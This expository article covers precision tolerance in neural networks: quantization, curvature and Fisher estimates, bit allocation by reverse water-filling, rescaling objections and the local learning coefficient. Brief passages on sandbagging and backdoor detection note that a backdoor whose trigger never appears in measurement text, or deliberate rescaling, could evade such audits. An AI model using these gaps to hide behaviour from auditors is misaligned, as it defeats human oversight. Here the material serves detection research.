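# Using tolerance to precision loss as a signal of what network components compute

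## What it means for a network component to need precision

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets each weight to many digits, but the trained network rarely needs all of those digits. Engineers therefore use quantization, which rounds the weights to a small set of allowed values so that each one takes up less memory. This rounding does no visible harm in some parts of a network but ruins the output when applied to others. Engineers mostly plan around this difference, but it might also be useful in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, because a part that has to be exact could be one that matters or one that does a particular kind of work.

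### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in.

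A layer's two kinds of working part are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons, also called feed-forward neurons. An attention head moves information between positions by computing how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copying information from the relevant tokens' streams into the current token's stream. An MLP neuron works on one token at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as matching the stream against one stored pattern of weights, then adding a second stored pattern to the stream, scaled by how good the match was. About two-thirds of a model's weights are in the feed-forward layers and the remaining third are in attention, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

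A component here is any part of a network singled out for study, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a direction in weight space. Because attention heads and feed-forward layers contribute by addition, it makes sense to ask what each one adds and what the output would be without it.

### Ways of measuring damage

The most common measure of how much rounding harms a model is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, the loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

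KL divergence measures how much a rounded model's predictions q differ from the original model's predictions p. It is the sum over tokens k of p(k) · log(p(k)/q(k)). If the original model splits its prediction 70 to 30 between two words and the rounded model splits it 60 to 40, the divergence is about 0.022; if the two agree exactly, it is zero. The loss can stay the same while a model changes a lot, because better predictions on some tokens cancel worse ones on others. KL divergence is never negative, so changes on different tokens can't cancel. It also requires only the original model for comparison, not correct answers. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, prefer it for these reasons and regard it as a much stronger constraint on behaviour than the loss.

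### Rounding one weight

Suppose that the weights of some component lie between −0.8 and 1.2, a range that Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) use as an example in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*. The bit-width is the number of bits per weight, and b bits can label 2^b different values. Spread evenly over the range, those values form a grid, and the gap between neighbours is the step size: the range divided by 2^b − 1. Rounding moves each weight to the nearest grid value. For a weight of 0.30 it goes like this:

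| Bit-width | Grid values | Step size | 0.30 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.298 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.533 | 0.233 |

The rounding error is at most half a step. If errors are spread evenly within that limit, the average squared error is the step size squared, divided by 12. Each extra bit roughly halves the step size, which cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

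A single weight can keep its exact value by chance when precision is reduced. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) gives the example of the whole numbers 4 and 13, which are 0100 and 1101 in four-bit binary. Keeping only the first two bits of each leaves 4 unchanged but lowers 13 to 12. The 4 is unchanged only because its binary form ends in zeros, which has nothing to do with any network. And if a network behaves the same with 12 in place of 13, it did not need the last two bits of 13 either.

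### Precision tolerance

A component's precision tolerance is the coarsest step size at which the damage to the network stays under a chosen limit. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) measure it for whole models by finding the smallest number of grid values that keeps the rise in loss within 0.5, which corresponds to multiplying the perplexity by about 1.65. Another approach is to fix the bit-width and measure the damage. *MixFrag* (2026) does this for vision transformers, which process images, by rounding each component alone to 2 bits and scoring the result by KL divergence. The scores vary widely between components, and neither a component's depth in the network nor its number of weights fully explains them.

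Any such figure depends on choices that have little to do with the component, such as how much loss is acceptable. Helcig and colleagues compressed four language models to two standards. Keeping at least 99% of the original benchmark scores took between 3.3 and 4.7 bits per weight. Keeping the next-token probabilities almost unchanged, so that the rounded model could agree with the original on about 99% of tokens, took between 5.0 and 6.6. Whether Llama-3.3-70B needs more precision than Qwen3-32B depends on the standard. Both need 3.59 bits under the looser one, but under the stricter one Llama needs 6.55 and Qwen only 4.98.

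The choice of grid also affects how much precision is needed. Many quantization schemes centre the grid on zero. In the example above, the grid would then cover −1.2 to 1.2, including a stretch with no weights, which increases the step by 20% and the squared error by 44%. For the same Llama-3.1-8B model doing the same job, Helcig and colleagues needed 7.0 bits per weight to reach the strict standard on a centred grid and 5.5 on a fitted one.

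The choice of metric also matters. According to the title of *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), a model's perplexity can look normal even when rounding has damaged the features that researchers use to interpret its internal activity.

The least obvious influence on a component's measured tolerance is the choice of inputs. Scherlis and Belrose tested a small digit-reading network and found that some pixels are never used in the test images. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the measured behaviour, so their tolerance is unlimited, but only for that set of images.

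### Where the idea comes from

The link between precision and importance goes back to attempts to make networks smaller. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla asked which weights they could delete from a network that recognised handwritten digits. They defined a weight's saliency as the rise in training error when it is deleted. Testing every weight that way would have taken too long, so they estimated saliency from curvature, which is how fast the error climbs as a weight moves away from its trained value. On a network with 2,578 free parameters, the estimates matched the real damage for about the first 800 deletions, then were too low. In an earlier, larger network, they removed an entire layer that the saliencies suggested was expendable. The squared error on test data rose by half, but the network misclassified fewer digits than before, so whether the layer was expendable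 depended on the measure used. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), Hassibi and Stork argued that the method often removes the wrong weights, and proposed one that also accounts for interactions between pairs of weights.

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) treats the precision of weights as a coding problem. A sender must transmit a network's weights, followed by corrections for the network's errors, and the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Earlier schemes of this kind gave every weight the same precision, which Hinton and van Camp called "a terrible waste of bits", since a network may predict just as well with some of its weights stated very roughly. They instead added random noise to each weight and let training adjust the amount. A noisier weight takes fewer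 bits to send but makes the corrections longer, so training should leave a weight noisy only where the network can tolerate it. The learned noise level therefore indicates how much imprecision each weight can tolerate.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber put the idea in geometric form in a 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, though later work usually cites their longer 1997 article, *Flat Minima*. A flat minimum is a large region of weight space in which the error stays small, so many of its weights can be specified with low precision, whereas weights in a sharp minimum need high precision. They drew the largest box around the trained weights within which all the weights can change at once without pushing the error above a tolerable level. A weight's precision is half the box's width along that weight's axis, and the sum of the negative logarithms of these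 half-widths is the number of bits needed to describe the network. Because the weights change together, a weight's precision measured this way can differ from its precision when it is changed alone.

Researchers wanted flat minima because they expected such networks to do better on new data. The 2017 paper *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* argues that most notions of flatness fail for deep networks. In a network of rectifier units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, multiplying the weights going into a unit by ten and dividing those coming out by ten leaves the network's output the same. But the outgoing weights now tolerate only a tenth of the error. The same problem affects precision tolerance. Fitting the grid to a component's own range avoids the problem when the whole component is rescaled, but not when a single neuron inside it is.

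### Taking a part away

Le Cun and colleagues used small changes to the weights to estimate the effect of deletion. Interpretability researchers now mostly measure that effect directly by ablation, which means replacing a component's output while the model runs and measuring how much the prediction changes. Suppose a neuron's output is 3 on the current input, 2 on average over a dataset, and 5 on another input drawn at random.

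- Zero ablation replaces the 3 with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with 2.
- Resample ablation replaces it with 5.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson treat all of these as attempts to measure how well the model could have done without the component. They point out that a replacement can do harm both by deleting information the model was using and by "spoofing" the later layers, which means feeding them a signal that belongs to a different input. Spoofing is one reason different forms of ablation can give the same component different scores.

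Ablation tests what happens when a component is removed, whereas precision tolerance measures how exactly the component must be specified if it stays. Rounding a weight on a grid whose only value is zero is the same as deleting it, but on finer grids the two methods can disagree completely. Suppose two weights, 10.06 and 10.04, act on the same input x with opposite signs, so that together they contribute 0.02x. Deleting both changes the result by 0.02x. Rounding both to one decimal place gives 10.1 and 10.0, which together contribute 0.1x, a change of 0.08x. Rounding therefore does four times as much damage as deletion, and a map of precision needs would flag a pair of weights that could be removed with little harm.

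In the reverse case, a component is essential but needs hardly any precision. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found an example when they trained small networks on noisy examples to decide whether a point's horizontal coordinate was above zero. With their method, each network ended up with a single working hidden unit, whose weight from the horizontal input was 30 or −30. A weight that large makes the unit act almost like a switch, so changing it from 30 to 25 makes almost no difference, but deleting the unit would reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

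That unit's connections show what it was for, because it took input from the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Neither measurement would have revealed its purpose.

### Three claims

People who hope to use precision tolerance as a signal may have any of three things in mind:

1. **Importance.** The components with low tolerance are the ones that the model depends on.
2. **Function.** The pattern of tolerance, across components or across tasks, says what the components compute.
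3. **Concealment.** An unusual pattern betrays a behaviour that the model does not show in ordinary use, such as deliberate underperformance on a test (sandbagging) or a response to a planted trigger (a backdoor).

A component's tolerance to precision loss could indicate its importance without indicating its function, or the reverse. A method like *MixFrag* gives every component one number, and those numbers could rank the components perfectly by importance without distinguishing a head that tracks grammar from one that copies names. Conversely, if weights that hold memorised passages tolerated noise differently from weights that do general work, tolerance would be evidence of function even if the model could do without both groups.

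Detecting a hidden behaviour might not require knowing which component is responsible or what it computes. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks which had overfitted their training data, and so did badly on new data, occupy smaller regions of weight space than networks that generalise well. They interpreted the smaller region as a sign of more complex learned behaviour. If a concealed behaviour also made a model more complex, a single figure for the whole model could reveal it. But even if tolerance revealed each component's importance and function, a backdoor could escape notice if its trigger never appeared in the text used to measure the damage from lost precision. Weights used only to respond to the trigger would then look as tolerant as the weights on a pixel that is always blank.

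## How curvature and rate-distortion theory turn error tolerance into bits

Rounding each component of a large model in turn and measuring the damage would take a very long time, so most methods estimate the damage from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. The same approach can estimate the damage from deleting a weight, so we can use it to work out when the precision a component needs should match its importance and when it should not.

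### The second-order estimate

Suppose one weight moves by a small amount d from its trained value. If the loss is smooth, it changes by approximately

g·d + ½·h·d²

Here g is the slope of the loss at the trained value, and h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. Training lowers the loss, and at a minimum the slope is zero, which leaves only ½·h·d². Doubling the error d therefore quadruples the increase in loss. An error of 0.1 in a weight with curvature 4 raises the loss by 0.02, as does an error of 0.2 in a weight with curvature 1.

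A whole network has a curvature for each weight and an interaction for each pair of weights. The Hessian matrix, H, holds all of them. Its entry hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. For two weights, the estimated damage is

½·(h₁₁·d₁² + 2·h₁₂·d₁·d₂ + h₂₂·d₂²)

For any number of weights, the second-order change in loss is ½·dᵀHd, a sum over all pairs of weights, where d is the vector of weight changes and H is the Hessian. The Hessian has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, which came to 6.5 million for the digit-reading network of Le Cun and colleagues, with its roughly 2,600 weights. They kept only the diagonal, which holds the curvatures of single weights and takes about as much work to compute as the slopes.

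*Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (Yoshida and Ichikawa, 2026) derives the curvature of each weight in a matrix that maps a list of inputs to a list of outputs. If we ignore interactions, the weight from input j to output i has a curvature of about aⱼ·bᵢ, where aⱼ is the average square of the input and bᵢ is how sharply the loss responds to the output. A weight has no curvature if its input is always zero, like a pixel that is blank in every test image. If its input is active in only one text out of 1,000, the weight has a thousandth of the curvature it would have if the input were always active. Curvature therefore combines how much a weight matters when the model uses it with how often the model uses it.

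### Fisher information

Fisher information depends only on the model's predictions, whereas the Hessian of the loss also depends on the correct answers. For a single weight, the Fisher information is the squared slope of an output's log-probability with respect to that weight, averaged over all possible outputs according to the probabilities the model gives them, and then over inputs. These values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, F. Each off-diagonal entry is the same average, but with the product of the slopes for two different weights in place of the square.

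*Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (Orr, Ribar and Luschi, 2025) shows that a small change d in the weights produces a KL divergence of about ½·dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix. This has no linear term because the divergence is never negative and is zero when the weights are unchanged.

For example, a model with a single weight w might give one word probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and another word probability 1 − p. Its Fisher information is p·(1 − p), which is 0.21 when the split is 70 to 30. Moving the split to 60 to 40 takes a change of 0.442 in the weight, so the estimated KL divergence is ½ × 0.21 × 0.442², or 0.0205. The exact value, from the previous section, is about 0.022.

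*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains when the Fisher matrix and the Hessian coincide. For the usual losses, the Hessian is the Fisher matrix plus a term that multiplies the model's errors by the curvature of the network's output. This term vanishes if the model fits its data perfectly, and it averages to zero if the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the outputs. A language model can at best meet the second condition, because the next word is rarely certain.

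Many papers compute the "empirical Fisher" instead of the true Fisher. It uses only the slope for the output that occurred in the data, while the true Fisher averages over the model's own predictions. In the one-weight model at 70 to 30, the two agree at 0.21 if the first word follows 70% of the time. If it always follows, the empirical version gives 0.09. If the model also predicts that word with 99% confidence, the empirical version is 0.0001, while the true value is 0.0099.

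Kunstner and colleagues show that this is a general problem. As a model fits its training data more closely, the empirical Fisher shrinks towards zero even where the Hessian does not. Near a minimum, the empirical Fisher is accurate only if the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data for its size. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already called it considerably less useful as a measure of curvature. Yet Yoshida and Ichikawa list it among the standard assumptions behind estimates of rounding damage.

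In a map of precision needs, the bias would make weights that the model uses mainly on memorised passages look more tolerant than they are, because the model predicts those passages almost perfectly. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one output at random from the model's own prediction, and using the slope for that output, avoids the problem without extra computation. They also warn that statisticians often use the name "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher, so readers can't tell from the name alone which quantity a paper computed.

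### Dividing a fixed number of bits

Each extra bit cuts the average squared rounding error to about a quarter, as the previous section showed, and the expected damage falls with it. *BAQ* (2025) notes that the underlying figure of step²/12 is an approximation for fine grids. If the step is proportional to the spread of the component's weights, the expected damage per weight is

½·h·c·σ²·4^(−b)

where h is the component's average curvature, σ² is the variance of its weights, b is the number of bits per weight and c depends on the rounding method. For weights with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, no method can get c below 1, according to the rate-distortion bound that *Q-Palette* (2025) uses.

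How should an engineer divide a fixed number of bits between components? Suppose two components of equal size each suffer one unit of damage. Moving a bit per weight from one to the other raises the damage in the component that loses the bit to 4 and lowers it in the other to ¼, so the total rises from 2 to 4.25. The same holds for a small fraction of a bit. The total is lowest when every component suffers the same damage per weight, which means that hᵢ·σᵢ²·4^(−bᵢ) is the same for all of them. Taking logarithms and fixing the average number of bits gives the allocation formula:

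bᵢ = average + ½·log₂(hᵢ·σᵢ² / G)

G is the geometric mean of h·σ² over all the components. *SPECTRA* (2026) derives the formula to compress a model's stored attention data and credits it to a 1963 paper by Huang and Schultheiss. If the components differ in size, larger ones get more weight in both averages.

If two components have h·σ² values of 4 and ¼, the geometric mean is 1. With an average of 3 bits, the formula therefore gives the first component 4 bits and the second 2. Giving both 3 bits would do slightly more than twice as much damage. Matching the better result with equal bit-widths would take about 0.54 extra bits per weight.

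Orr and colleagues reach the same formula with the Fisher information in place of h. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how much each factor would make bit-widths vary across weight matrices. The standard deviation was 0.88 bits for Fisher information, 0.47 for the size of the weights and 0.03 for the shape of their distribution. So a map of bit-widths mostly reflects curvature, but weight size also has a large effect and may have little to do with what a component does.

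They tested the estimate by adding random noise to one weight matrix at a time. The measured KL divergence followed the prediction in most models, but in the Gemma 3 family the estimate was too high for some matrices in the early layers. Allocating bits by the formula helped in 8 of 11 models, saving up to 0.25 bits per weight, though the Gemma models were the main exception.

The logarithm in the formula compresses large differences in sensitivity into a few bits. The most and least sensitive matrices in Llama 3.1 8B differ by a factor of about 6,000 in average Fisher information, which becomes a gap of 6.3 bits if their weights are the same size. A weight whose input is active in one text out of 1,000 would get only about five bits fewer than if the input were always active. A component with one bit more may be four times as sensitive, which matters when reading bit-widths as importance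 scores.

Exactly how many extra bits a more sensitive component gets depends on the rounding method. *RateQuant* (2026) gives the example of a method whose damage falls by a factor of 3.48 per bit, rather than the 4 assumed by the standard formula. A component 2.7 times as sensitive as the average then gets 0.80 extra bits instead of 0.72.

### Components that get no bits

The formula can also give a negative number of bits. With an average of half a bit per weight, the two components in the example would get 1.5 and −0.5 bits. Since a component can't have fewer than zero bits, the less sensitive one gets none and the other gets the whole budget, 1 bit per weight.

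Engineers call the general rule reverse water-filling. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) describes it with a water level, set so that the total damage equals the amount allowed. Components whose h·σ² lies below the level get no bits, and each of the others gets enough bits to bring its damage down to the level. A smaller bit budget raises the level, so more components get no bits.

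A component that gets no bits has only one allowed value for all its weights, and if that value is zero, the rule has in effect deleted the component. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, *SPECTRA* applied the rule to the stored vectors that attention heads use to judge the relevance of earlier tokens. With an average budget of 1 bit per dimension, about 768 of the 1,024 dimensions effectively remained.

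*WaterSIC* (2026) argues that earlier methods departed from water-filling by giving every column of a weight matrix the same number of bits. A bit map with one number per matrix can't show whether some columns need far more precision than others.

### Comparing rounding with deletion

Deleting a weight moves it from its trained value w to zero, so the second-order estimate of the increase in loss is ½·h·w², where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. Le Cun and colleagues called this estimate the weight's saliency in Optimal Brain Damage. They trained the network, computed every weight's saliency, deleted the weights with the lowest saliency and repeated these steps. The loss rose much less than when they deleted the smallest weights first. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 of the 2,578 weights with almost no change in performance on either training or test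 data.

The effects of rounding and deleting a weight depend on the same curvature, so a small example can show when the two rank weights the same way. Suppose a rise in loss of 0.005 is acceptable. Weight A is large, and the loss curves gently around it, while weight B is small, and the loss curves sharply around it.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Curvature | 1 | 25 |
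| Largest acceptable error | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Cost of deletion | 2 | 0.125 |
| Bits on a shared grid from −2 to 2 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Bits on a grid fitted to each weight | 4.3 | 2.3 |

Weight B tolerates only a fifth of the error that A tolerates, but deleting A costs 16 times as much as deleting B. On a shared grid, the bit-widths therefore give the opposite ranking to deletion. The rounding error is at most half a step, so A needs steps of 0.2. Twenty of those cover the range from −2 to 2, and log₂(20) is 4.3. B needs steps of 0.04, so the same range takes 100 of them, or 6.6 bits. (This count puts a grid value in the middle of each step. Putting values at both ends of the range would add up to a quarter of a bit here.)

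If each weight has its own grid, reaching only as far as the weight's own size in either direction, A still needs 4.3 bits. B now has to cover only the range from −0.1 to 0.1, which takes five steps, or 2.3 bits, and the ranking agrees with deletion. This isn't a coincidence. On such a grid, the number of bits is log₂ of the weight's size divided by its largest acceptable error. Since the square of that error is 2 × limit / h, the formula becomes

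bits = ½·log₂(deletion cost / limit)

Deleting A raises the loss by 400 times the limit, and half of log₂(400) is 4.3 bits. Deleting B raises it by 25 times the limit, which gives 2.3 bits.

Whether bits and ablation agree therefore depends on the choice of grid. With fitted grids, the number of bits is the increase in loss from deletion, expressed on a logarithmic scale, so measuring it adds nothing to ablation. With a shared grid, it depends only on curvature and can rank components in the opposite order from ablation. The allocation formula behaves like the fitted grid because it multiplies curvature by the variance of the weights. For a component whose weights average zero, ½·h·σ² is the average increase in loss from deleting one of its weights.

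If fitted bit-widths and zero ablation still disagree in a real network, at least one of the approximations behind the formulas must have failed.

### Weights that act together

Adding up the loss increase from each weight separately ignores interactions between weights. The contributions of the previous section's two weights, 10.06 and 10.04, almost cancel each other out. If the input is 1 and the loss is half the squared change in their combined contribution, deleting either weight alone raises the loss by about 50, because nothing then cancels the other. The diagonal estimate for deleting both is therefore 101, but the actual increase is 0.0002.

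Interactions between weights matter less for rounding than for deletion. Rounding moves some weights up and others down, more or less at random, so the products of their errors tend to average out, leaving only the diagonal terms. Deletion moves every weight by its own value, so these products don't average out. Curvature should therefore predict how much precision a whole attention head needs better than it predicts the effect of removing the head.

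*From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues, 2026) shows a weakness in the averaging by comparing separate and joint estimates for three of the matrices inside an attention layer. The two match on average damage, but the separate estimates understate how much the damage varies, so they miss the unusually bad cases.

Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon takes interactions between weights into account. It deletes a weight and then adjusts all the others to compensate as well as possible. The increase in loss from deleting weight q is then w²/(2·[H⁻¹]qq), where [H⁻¹]qq is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian. Without interactions, this reduces to ½·h·w².

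Suppose two weights have nearly the same effect, each with a curvature of 1 and an interaction of 0.9 between them, and we delete one whose value is 1. Optimal Brain Damage holds the other weight fixed and estimates that the loss rises by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon lets the remaining weights adjust, so the other weight grows by 0.9 to compensate and the estimated rise is only 0.095.

Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions between weights in every problem they studied. One was a nine-weight network trained on XOR, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one Optimal Brain Damage selected, left a network that could no longer learn the task even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon selected a different weight, and the network still worked perfectly without it. On another task, built from logical rules, Optimal Brain Surgeon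 cut a network from 58 weights to 14 with no loss of accuracy. Hassibi and Stork suggested that the rules could be recovered from a network that small. Curvature helps explain the network's function here, but only by removing weights that don't need explaining.

GPTQ, a widely used rounding method, relies on the same mathematics. It rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the errors made so far. *WaterSIC* shows that, in this setting, the best step size for a column depends on how much of its input is unpredictable from the earlier inputs. A column could therefore need little precision because its input is redundant, even if that input carries essential information.

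A related problem is that a single number can misstate the sensitivity of a whole matrix. Yoshida and Ichikawa prove that, in the worst case, it can be wrong by a factor of √(κ(A)·κ(B)), where κ(A) is the ratio between the largest and smallest sensitivity on the input side of the matrix and κ(B) is the same ratio on the output side. For typical matrices in language models, this factor ranges from about 10 to 10¹³. The worst case occurs only when an error falls entirely in the most or least sensitive direction, and rounding errors usually spread over many directions. Even so, one sensitivity score per matrix can't guarantee the right ranking.

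### Large errors and unfinished training

The second-order estimate describes the loss only near the trained weights, and rounding to a coarse grid can move them far away. A large error can destroy a confident prediction even when small errors barely change it. For example, if the one-weight model gives a word a probability of 99%, its Fisher information is only 0.0099, so the weight looks very tolerant. But if rounding moves the weight far enough to make the split 50 to 50, the estimated KL divergence is 0.10, while the actual value is 0.64.

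Orr and colleagues therefore expect the approximation to work better at higher bit-widths. It is even less reliable for deletion, because removing weight A is an error of 2.0, 20 times the error that A tolerates. Le Cun and colleagues gave large errors like this and interactions between weights as reasons why their predictions fell short after about 800 deletions. *Radio* (Young, 2025) reduces the problem by measuring the sensitivities again on the rounded model after each new allocation of bits.

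The estimate also assumes that the model is at a minimum. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) observe in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that there is no clear way to check this in practice. If the loss still had a slope of 0.1 with respect to weight A, an error of 0.1 in that weight could raise or lower the loss by 0.01 from the slope alone, twice the limit in the example. Across many weights, these changes would tend to cancel if the rounding errors were random. Using KL divergence from the trained model instead of the loss removes the problem, because the trained model always minimizes that divergence.

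Where the curvature is zero, the second-order estimate can't be used to determine how much error the network tolerates. Urdshals and colleagues argue that these flat directions affect how far a whole model can be compressed more than curvature does.

### Equivalent networks with different curvature

The rescaling objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* applies to these formulas. Multiplying a layer's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the outputs of a rectifier network unchanged. But it lowers the curvature of the incoming weights by a factor of α² and raises that of the outgoing weights by the same factor. If α is 10, the outgoing weights need 3.3 more bits on a shared grid and the incoming weights need 3.3 fewer. Two networks that compute the same thing in the same way could therefore have opposite precision maps.

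The paper proves that any minimum with nonzero curvature has equivalent networks whose largest curvature is arbitrarily high. It also proves that the region of nearly constant loss around a minimum has infinite volume, because the set of equivalent networks extends without bound. It concludes that nothing about a function's behaviour can be inferred from the geometry of weight space without first specifying how the weights represent the function.

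One reply is to measure precision relative to the size of the weights. Rescaling by α multiplies w² by α² and divides h by α², so h·w² stays the same. The loss increase from deleting a weight, the number of bits on a fitted grid and the formula's bit allocation also stay the same. But suppose a component has two weights, each with a value of 1 and a curvature of 1, and rescaling changes only one of them, to a value of 10 and a curvature of 0.01. The component's average curvature is now 0.505 and its average squared weight is 50.5, so the formula gives it 2.3 more bits, although the network behaves exactly as before. Fitting a separate grid to each neuron's weights would avoid this.

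Relative precision doesn't help when an equivalent network mixes weights together. Orr and colleagues point out that rotating the axes of weight space shouldn't make a model harder to compress, but it does change an estimate that uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Attention heads allow a similar change. A head computes relevance with two matrices, one for the current token (the query matrix) and one for earlier tokens (the key matrix). Only their product affects the result, so many transformations of the query matrix can be undone in the key matrix. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues calculate that this leaves at least 49,152 directions in each layer of GPT-2 along which nothing changes to second order, yet separate estimates for the two matrices predict damage there. A precision figure for the pair is therefore more meaningful than one for either matrix alone.

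Another reply is to measure damage by the change in the model's outputs. Young uses the average squared change. KL divergence is another option, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* itself notes that it doesn't depend on how the weights represent the function. Two equivalent networks then get the same damage for the same change in behaviour. But measuring outputs doesn't determine what size of weight error counts as equally imprecise in the two networks, so it also needs a relative scale for weight errors.

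*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) responds that rescaling changes the slopes of the loss as well as its curvature, so the same objection would count against training by gradient descent, which plainly works. This is a fair defence of curvature as a practical tool, but it supports comparisons between networks only if training tends to leave them with similar scalings.

Raw curvature can mislead if someone rescales a network on purpose. Changing the scale of a few layers takes very little computation and leaves every output the same, but it could make a sensitive component look tolerant. An auditor who relied on raw curvature would first have to put the network into a standard scaling.

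## Compressibility as a measure of a whole model's complexity

Rescaling is one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing its output. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values. We can measure the volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss stays nearly as low. Unlike curvature, this volume reflects how far the weights can move in directions that don't change the loss.

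### The local learning coefficient

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both zero after training, and we accept any rise in loss up to ε. If the loss rises by w₁² + w₂², the acceptable settings form a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area. If the loss rises by w₁² alone, the second weight doesn't affect the loss and the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so halving ε reduces the area by only 29%.

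In general, the volume of the acceptable region of weights shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as the allowed error ε approaches zero. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls the exponent λ the local learning coefficient (LLC). Each bit of a description can halve the region where the weights might lie, so placing them within the acceptable region takes about λ·log₂(1/ε) bits, plus a constant. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

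| Rise in loss | Curvatures at the minimum | LLC | Bits at ε = 1/256, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 and 2 | 1 | 8 |
| w₁² | 2 and 0 | 1/2 | 4 |
| w₁²·w₂⁴ | 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 2 |

In the last row, moving both weights to 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.016, four times the limit, even though their zero curvatures suggest that neither weight matters.

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the LLC is d/2, where d is the number of weights. Flat directions reduce it. Curvature affects only the constant, which is why Urdshals and colleagues rank curvature below flat directions as an influence on compressibility. This ranking is certain to hold only when the tolerance ε is very small. For example, making the loss 100 times as sharp along one weight adds 3.3 bits at any tolerance. Making the loss completely flat along that weight removes 4 bits at ε = 1/256, which is only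 slightly more.

Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, so the rescaling objection that undermines raw curvature does not apply to it. But because rescaling does change bit-widths on a shared grid, no single formula can convert an LLC into a bit-width for every network.

### Estimating it

Nobody can compute the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around their trained values. Each step combines a move down the slope of the loss, a random push and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

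λ ≈ nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss of the trained model)

where n is the number of data points and β controls how strongly the loss confines the walk. A weight with ordinary curvature adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss. It adds this amount whether the curve is sharp or gentle, because a sharper curve keeps the weight within a narrower range. Each such weight therefore contributes ½ to the LLC, and a free weight contributes nothing.

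The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, a special case where mathematicians have worked out the true values. For most other networks the true values are unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing models that differ in only one respect. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that the walk is not guaranteed to settle into the right distribution, and that tuning it can take a lot of effort when the true value is unknown.

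### Two-part codes

Hinton and van Camp's message, which contains the weights followed by the corrections, is a two-part code. Their rule of choosing the shortest total message is the minimum description length principle. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that stores its data in a lookup table. The receiver needs no corrections, but the table takes as many bits as the data, so the message is no shorter than the data itself.

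Urdshals and colleagues prove a result about how long the message has to be. Their code gives shorter names to predictions that occupy more of weight space, because the sender can state the weights for those predictions less precisely. With n data points, the best tolerance is about 1/n. A coarser description would add more to the corrections than it saved on the weights, while a finer one would spend bits on distinctions too small for n data points to reveal. Setting ε to 1/n in the formula for the LLC gives

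excess length ≈ λ·log₂(n)

The excess is relative to a sender who already knows the true probabilities, and the full theorem includes smaller terms. With a million data points, a model with 1,000 weights and no flat directions has an LLC of 500 and an excess of about 10,000 bits. A model of the same size with an LLC of 125 would have an excess of about 2,500 bits.

The theorem assumes that the model can match the true probabilities exactly and that the data points are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the second assumption a severe weakness for language, where each word depends on earlier ones. They can partly avoid this problem by treating each long chunk of training text as one data point. Even so, they say their framework does not yet explain abilities that a model gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the methods developers use to turn a raw language model into an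 assistant.

### From volume to bits per weight

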